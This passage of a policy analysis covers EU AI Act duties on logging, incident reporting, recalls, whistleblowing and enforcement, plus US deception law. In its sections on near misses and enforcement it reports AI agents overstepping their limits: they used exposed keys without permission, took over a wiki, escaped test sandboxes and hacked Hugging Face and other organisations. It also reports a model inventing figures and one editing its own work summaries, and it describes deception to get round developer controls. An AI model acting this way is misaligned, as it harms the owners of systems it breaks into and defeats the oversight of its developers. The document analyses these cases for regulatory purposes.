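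A consistent exclusion of that kind also helps to keep the office agent out of the high-risk class, which gives its provider a second reason to write one. A chain that ignored the exclusion would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to meet them. That is reasonable if the provider warned its customers. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and they should specify how clear the warning has to be, because an agent that can use any website or database can rank job applicants even if its manual forbids it.

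## Records, incident reports and withdrawal after release

Suppose the software firm updates its hiring tool, and the new version lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment. Many of those applicants are women who stopped work to care for children. The tool has already passed its conformity assessment, so someone has to notice the fault, trace it to the update and get it corrected. The AI Act's rules for each of these tasks will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. Companies have proposed similar rules, but only for frontier models.

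### What the log must contain

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these logs must help people monitor a system in use and recognise when it presents a risk or has changed substantially. The Act lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

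Other providers decide for themselves what to record. If the hiring tool logged only the time and score of each application, the firm could see that scores fell after Monday but not whose scores they were. If it also logged the software version and the features that lowered each score, the firm could probably find the cause in an afternoon.

Both the firm and the supermarket chain must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. That is long enough to investigate a sudden fault, but an applicant who learns a year later that the tool penalised career gaps may find that her score has been deleted.

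In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, for comment. Its headings cover how to choose the events to log, when to reconsider that choice, and how to store and protect the records. One heading concerns events that may indicate a substantial modification, and these ought to include the firm's update. The part on biometric systems has a heading on the people who review matches, but no other heading mentions the people who oversee a system.

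That omission could matter because, as Janssen argues, a plain log may satisfy part of the recording duty without providing evidence that oversight was possible. Janssen relies on Article 14 rather than reading Article 12 as requiring more than a log. The final standard could require entries on who could intervene, and until when, under its heading on helping deployers monitor their systems.

Better entries alone would not reveal the career-gap fault, though. Janssen's argument leaves out fairness, which depends on many decisions, and somebody has to compare hundreds of scores to judge it.

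### Monitoring the tool after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as customers use it, and to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements. The provider's plan for doing so is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to lay down a template for these plans by February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced that with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A firm that waits for the guidance will have three months to set up its data collection before the rules for hiring tools start.

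The firm also never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and no template can solve that problem. The best evidence comes from the recruiter's random sample of 40 ordinary rejections a day, of which about 3% were mistakes before the update. If the rate rose to 8%, she would find about three mistakes on Monday instead of one, which could easily be luck. By Friday she would have found about 16 in 200 files instead of six, most of them involving applicants with career gaps, which would be unlikely to be luck.

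The firm learns this only if the chain reports it. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", so the firm should contractually require its customers to send such figures regularly.

### When a fault becomes a serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an update makes a CV-screening system penalise career gaps, this may well be indirect discrimination against women, which would fall under the last category. If the update instead made the system misread two-column CVs, just as many people might miss out on a job without it counting as a serious incident.

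Once the chain identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the firm and then the market surveillance authority. Under Article 73, the firm must report to the authority as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It has at most 15 days from when it or, "where applicable", the chain became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A firm that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

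Some products have different reporting rules. Under the AI Act, the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump reports only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting system. A company that built a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model would normally report to the AI Office.

The firm's engineers will want to repair the update at once, but Article 73 forbids them to alter the tool during an investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft warns against replacing the components involved, overwriting data and disabling monitoring tools. The engineers can handle this by saving a copy of the faulty version, telling the authority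 the same day and then restoring the old version. That would be harder with a system that keeps learning from each new case.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to tell its customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

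Withdrawing an AI system stops further supply, so the firm could not sell the tool to another supermarket, but the chain could keep using its copy. Recalling a system means getting it back from customers or disabling it. An authority that wants to protect the chain's applicants should therefore order a recall or a correction.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If it finds that the tool breaks the Act, it can give the firm up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. If the firm does not act adequately, the authority must provisionally restrict the tool on its national market or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months to decide. Otherwise, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must also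 act. An authority can also demand changes to a tool that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Suppose the chain notices the fault on Friday, the firm reports it two weeks later, the authority finishes its evaluation in a week, and the firm takes its full 15 working days. The fault would last 35 working days. At the higher error rate, the tool would wrongly reject about 11 more people a day among the 220 whose files nobody reads, or about 385 more over the whole period.

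The quickest protection is therefore the chain's duty to suspend a tool when it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights. Suspending the tool could stop the harm on the first Friday, provided the chain has people ready to read 400 applications a day.

### Incidents involving the most capable models

The European Commission's draft guidance does not cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, whose providers report serious incidents under Article 55. The Act sets no fixed deadlines for these reports, but the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does. In its June framework, Anthropic proposes a single deadline for four kinds of "critical safety incident".

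On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced its own reporting policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the policy's three tracks and their target publication dates.

| Scheme | What sets off a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
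|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | The same |
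| Anthropic's proposal | Theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights | 15 days | A government agency |
| Anthropic's proposal | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days | The same |
| Anthropic's proposal | Loss of control that kills or injures somebody | 15 days | The same |
| Anthropic's proposal | A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | The same |
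| OpenAI's policy | Misalignment that needs little further investigation | Target of 6 business days | The public |
| OpenAI's policy | Misalignment that needs a minor investigation | Target of 12 business days | The public |
| OpenAI's policy | Complex cases, such as those affecting third parties | None fixed | The public, if OpenAI decides to publish |

The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. The provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Five days is a better limit than 15 for stolen weights, because a thief can copy them again and officials may need to warn possible targets. Anthropic would exempt incident reports from public records laws, so the public might never learn of an incident, whereas the goal of OpenAI's policy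 is publication.

OpenAI's policy is weakest for the largest incidents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the July hack of Hugging Face would have been handled on the track for complex cases, which has no fixed timetable. Some delay is reasonable when a company must first warn the victims, but it could still publish a short notice by a set date and the details later.

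### Near misses and internal use

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their definition, which covers events that "did or could have caused harm". The Code asks for data on near misses only as background to an incident that did happen. If an engineer stopped a model just before it shut down a power grid, the model's provider might not have to report it under these rules.

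Anthropic's fourth kind of incident can occur without harming anyone. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and the developer must judge whether the risk has materially increased. OpenAI's policy has the lowest threshold, covering behaviour that alarms its staff even if it does little damage.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the policy's first six cases include a model that found exposed access keys, used them without permission to look for a company's earnings, and invented the figures when that failed. OpenAI also found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. Regulators would want to know about such behaviour before it causes serious harm. OpenAI warned that the cases do not show how often its models misbehave, so nobody can use them to tell whether the problem is getting worse.

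Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki last spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode does not fit cleanly under either security breaches or serious harm in the Code. OpenAI's new disclosure policy could cover such a case, but the company's own technical staff would decide whether to publish it.

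Requiring a report of every near miss could overwhelm a small authority with trivial cases. In American aviation, NASA has run a separate, confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976, and the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI developers could report near misses through a similar system, and the short deadlines could apply only to actual harm.

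The rules also leave a gap for incidents during internal use. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, although other EU law still does. Signatories to the Code commit to tracking serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include training. However, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight. Since a research model can reach the internet before anyone sells it, the development exemption looks too broad for frontier models.

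### Harms that nobody traces to the system

A reporting deadline cannot start until somebody connects the harm with the AI. If the hiring tool had penalised career gaps since its first day, the chain would have seen no sudden rise in errors. The recruiter might have accepted a 3% error rate as normal without noticing which applicants most of the errors affected. The chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but a rejected applicant cannot see the others' scores.

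Harm is harder to trace to a general-purpose model. A fraud victim has no way of knowing which model wrote the messages. The Code asks providers to look for incidents in police reports, news, social media and research, and to tell outsiders how to report incidents to them directly. This should find some cases, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has no logs of what people do with copies on their own computers, and may never be able to confirm that its model was involved.

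### Risk reports every six months

Anthropic would also require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, whether or not anything had gone wrong. For each of the four dangers, the report would describe what the developer's models can do, how that could lead to harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Readers of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the evidence. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to note the nature of each redaction.

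These reports would cover some of what incident reports miss. They would include internal models if those were "substantially riskier" than the ones on sale, although the developer would presumably be the first to make that comparison. A model that staff began using in January might not appear in a report until June, and by then it could have helped to build its successor. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if progress speeds up. A better rule would require a short update whenever a developer starts using a much more capable model internally.

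### Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has wrongly classified or decided not to report. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report, whether they tell their employer or go straight to an authority. If the employer penalises a worker after a report, it must prove that the penalty was justified on other grounds. These rules would strongly protect an engineer at the software firm who reported that managers had hidden the career-gap fault from the authority.

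The directive is less useful to someone who sees a danger that breaks no rule, such as an engineer who thinks a lawful training run is poorly contained. The Code is broader, because its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true. But an example is weaker than a separate commitment, and Meta, for instance, has not signed the Code.

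Anthropic's proposal for US law would require anonymous internal reporting channels for employees and contractors. It would also ban retaliation against people who report in good faith to the authorities, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. The bans matter more than the channels, because managers who have decided to keep an incident quiet may ignore an anonymous message.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns and invites staff to report even if they are unsure whether something is misconduct. It directs contractors to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. When OpenAI announced the policy, it said the policy protects the right to make "protected disclosures", a term that usually means disclosures the law already covers.

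In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Companies can fairly object that public disclosure might help attackers, but that objection does not apply to reports that a regulator must keep confidential.

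## Who can enforce the rules, and what has happened so far

An engineer who wants to report that managers hid the career-gap fault needs an authority to report it to, but in November 2026 six EU countries had not named one. The authority also needs a rule to apply, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started, and when they do they will not cover every system in use.

### When each part of the Act applies

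The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Most high-risk duties would otherwise have started six days later. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, and the duty on AI literacy |
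| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses |
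| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Providers of new general-purpose models therefore had legal duties for a year before anyone could fine them for a breach.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 covers high-risk systems that are already on sale or in use when the duties begin. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act applies to the "operators" of these systems only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers as well as providers, so a supermarket chain that bought its hiring tool in November 2027 would probably not have to assign a trained reviewer, just as the software firm would not have to follow the design rules. The Act's bans and the GDPR would still apply.

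*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that such a hiring tool "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". A city council that used the same tool would have to comply by 2 August 2030, so applicants for council jobs would then gain protections that applicants for warehouse jobs might never get.

An exemption for older products can last longer for software than for physical goods. An old refrigerator eventually breaks and its owner buys one that meets the new rules, but a software firm can run the same tool on its servers for as long as customers pay. There is still a reasonable case for exempting older products, because firms could not have designed them to meet standards that did not exist, and product law often leaves goods already on the market alone.

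Much will depend on which updates count as a significant change. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment. The definition does not fit tools sold before the deadline well, because they never had that assessment. The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the question. Until the question is settled, cautious firms have a reason to put off large improvements, including retraining a model to remove a bias against women.

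Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the rule gives companies an incentive to sell their riskiest systems before the deadline, because those systems carry the most duties. Nobody has yet shown that companies are doing so. A large buyer can protect itself by requiring in its contract that the tool meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, no matter when it was first sold.

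### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The final delay was 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products, while the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

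The best argument for the delay was that the standards were late, so providers might have had to redo their work once a standard appeared. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the debate blamed the standards too much. Providers can comply without them, but the Act cannot work without national enforcers, which the member states had not put in place. She therefore considers the states' lateness the more substantial reason for the delay.

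Her point is convincing, but it also makes the delay harder to defend. Governments missed a deadline, and the amendment postponed companies' duties while doing little to make the governments hurry.

Civil society groups object that the EU rewrote safeguards before trying them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several European organisations, argues that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, money and timely standards. Soares also reports findings from the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures do not show whose arguments persuaded officials.

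Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other direction. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in 2027. The delay also makes people wait longer for any benefit the duties bring. It is easiest to justify for somebody who thinks the rules are right but that neither companies nor authorities were ready.

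In the supermarket example, one reviewer reading selected files could reverse the wrongful rejection of about ten applicants a day. Over sixteen months, or roughly 340 working days, a chain that reviewed nothing until the law required it would leave about 3,400 people wrongly rejected. That is an upper estimate, since real reviewers miss some mistakes and some chains will review files without being told to.

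### Who supervises which system

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they can obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. The European Data Protection Supervisor does this job for the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says it also supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in its group, developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the software firm builds its hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority is responsible for the tool, but the AI Office would be responsible if OpenAI sold its own hiring tool.

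For general-purpose models, the Commission can take increasingly serious steps through the Office:

- It can require documents and other information from the provider, which risks a fine if it refuses or gives misleading answers.
- If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code.
- It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

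The EU's AI Office may talk informally with the provider before each enforcement step. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Office can make that offer legally binding. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model. These powers are broad, but every step after the first depends on officials who can judge whether the provider's answers are true.

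Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, and predicts that until then officials will mostly follow up complaints. This seems likely, and that approach would favour companies whose users do not notice problems.

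The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Researchers and campaign groups asked for this kind of capacity in an open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much compute a company used and what its tests found.

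### Eleven states out of 27

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), relaying Politico, reported in November 2026 that 16 of the 27 had missed that deadline. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority. The other ten had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval.

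The Commission may take a state to court for this, and Lagodinsky has asked it to begin formal proceedings. A court case would take a long time, but the threat might be enough to get a provisional decision signed.

An appointed authority may not be able to enforce the rules. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found in April that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place, and that nine countries, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, were giving enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. These regulators understand technical equipment but may never have had to decide whether a hiring process discriminates.

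Article 77 of the Act partly compensates for this. It lets an equality body obtain the hiring tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not show whether the tool discriminates against people with career gaps, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test. This procedure should work well where both bodies exist and have staff, but not at all in a state without a market surveillance authority.

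Italy is further along than most countries. Its second implementing law appeared on 8 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), and lets the National Cybersecurity Agency inspect companies without notice. The agency already holds records on many of them under other laws. By the end of November it had not yet published its first decision.

### How large the fines can be

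The Act sets three ceilings on fines for companies. Each is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Large firm with €10 billion turnover | Small firm with €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €1.4 million |
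| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €600,000 |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €200,000 |

In the middle row, the most the firm could pay is €300 million, because 3% of its €10 billion turnover is more than €15 million. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same maximum of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the AI Office supervises a company's AI system, it can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that the company refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For the firm with €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

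These are maximum fines, and an authority must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated. The chance of being fined matters at least as much for deterrence as the size of the fine. Suppose the supermarket chain saves €150,000 a year by employing one reviewer instead of four. If it expected a fine of €1.5 million, it would lose money on average once the yearly chance of being fined rose above one in ten. In a country with no authority, the chain would face almost no risk of a fine.

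The 3% tier covers the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 16 and 26, but not the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 or the right to an explanation in Article 86. Each state decides how heavily to punish breaches of Articles 27 and 86, and how far it can fine public bodies. A council that skipped its assessment might therefore face no fine, although councils are among the few organisations that have to do one.

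In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He adds that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### From information requests to planned investigations

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission confirmed writing to more than 30 companies about the safety of their models and copyright. Mondaq instead reports that the 30 companies are only those that received the copyright questions. These companies had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal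 talks with the AI Office. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI's agents had left a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In a second set of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, Uuk notes.

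The Commission received the answers on 24 November and has imposed no sanction on OpenAI or Anthropic, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the answers.

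The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers disagree.

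The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use in the EU. OpenAI was not supplying Hugging Face with a model when OpenAI's agents broke in. The Commission has two better arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", although that phrase was probably meant for planned trials, not for a sealed test that reached the internet by mistake. If any of the models involved was already on sale, the exemption would matter much less.

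The Court of Justice may have to settle this, since it can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. If the companies won, the Act would not cover the stage of a model's life in which the summer's incidents took place unless lawmakers amended it.

By early December 2026 no authority appeared to have announced a fine under the AI Act. The Commission has, however, acted against technology companies under older laws. In January it opened an investigation of X under its law on online platforms over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July it fined Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, etailment reports. After four months it is too early to call enforcement of the AI Act a failure, and most of its duties are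 not yet enforceable.

### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose a woman who spent four years caring for her children applies to the supermarket chain, and the hiring tool rejects her because of the gap in her CV. Article 85 lets her complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think somebody broke the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision. If she complains under the GDPR, the data protection authority must tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if it does not.

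If the AI Office supervises the system, the applicant can use its online complaints tool, which requires her name and contact details. Help Net Security explains that the tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on such a model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously through another. The software firm could therefore use its channel to complain that a model's developer had withheld information, but the applicant could not.

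Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation from the chain if a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects her and she considers it harmful to her rights. The chain must explain what part the tool played and the main elements of the decision. A good answer, which she could take to a lawyer, might be that the tool ranked her 390th out of 400, that the gap lowered her score, and that no recruiter opened her file.

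She may have to wait for this right. Article 86 formally applies already, but the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk do not start until December 2027, and if the tool dates from before then, the chain may never owe her an explanation under the Act. The GDPR gives her a similar right if the decision was automated. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain, in a form people can understand, how it actually used a person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

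To get compensation, she would probably have to sue the chain for indirect sex discrimination. Under EU equality law, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. But those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, though a refusal to give any information may count against the employer. An explanation under Article 86 would give her a much better start.

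The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective AI system without proving negligence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products sold after that date. It compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

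If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives someone the wrong dose, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the pump broke a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent that harm. The AI Act's requirements for such products start only in August 2028, so until then a victim will have to rely on breaches of medical device law.

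The Commission had planned a second directive for cases like the job applicant's. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases it would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped the applicant only in part, because she would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault. But the disclosure rule would have given her a way to see the tool's test results, which the chain may not have.

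Consumer organisations can now bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, because Article 110 added the Act to the EU law on such actions. Job applicants are probably not acting as consumers, so a thousand of them rejected for the same reason may each need another legal route.

### Whether companies keep their promises

None of these remedies helps when a company breaks a voluntary promise, but researchers can at least check whether companies keep their promises. In July 2023 seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models before release, protection of model weights and public reports on what their models can do. Nine more companies joined later.

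Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tested these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

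The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so scores zero. Silence is easier to excuse on security than in any other area, so the 17% may understate what companies do. But the public gains little from a promise that no outsider can check, and a company could confirm that an outside firm had tested its security without revealing how the security works.

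It is simpler to check whether companies kept the commitments they made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, so 40% of the signatories had missed the deadline. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft, and it then missed its own deadline for the final version. This check is easy to repeat because the promise had a deadline and anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it does not measure the quality of the frameworks.

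Promises about resources are harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a team working on the control of superintelligent AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, after the team had broken up, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave it that amount and repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had not said when the team would receive each part of the computing power or how outsiders could measure it.

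Studies of this kind can miss promises that companies have withdrawn, such as Google's pledge on weapons or Anthropic's commitment to pause training. A researcher who compares either company's conduct only with its current commitments might find that it kept its word. Researchers should save each version of a company's commitments and score the company against the oldest as well as the latest.

### Deception law in the United States

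The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against some broken promises under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

The FTC has mostly used this law against exaggerated claims about what AI products can do. In September 2024 it announced several such cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the FTC, had never tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right 53% of the time in tests on general writing.

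One case under the same section concerned human oversight. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, without properly training staff or warning them about false matches. The FTC called this unfair rather than deceptive, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The FTC did not need an AI law to bring the case, but it acted only after Rite Aid had used the technology for years.

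Deception law would work well against specific false claims about safety, such as a developer's statement that outside experts had tested a model before release when they had not. The law is a poor fit for most safety frameworks, which contain phrases such as "we aim to" and which developers reserve the right to change. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who use a chatbot have never heard of its developer's framework. The law may even discourage clear promises, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague one.

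The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking the order that follows. Its priorities change with the administration. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, saying the order burdened AI innovation.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if one of the largest developers breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the developer publishes it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty would be 0.01% of a year's sales, whereas the European Commission could demand 3%.
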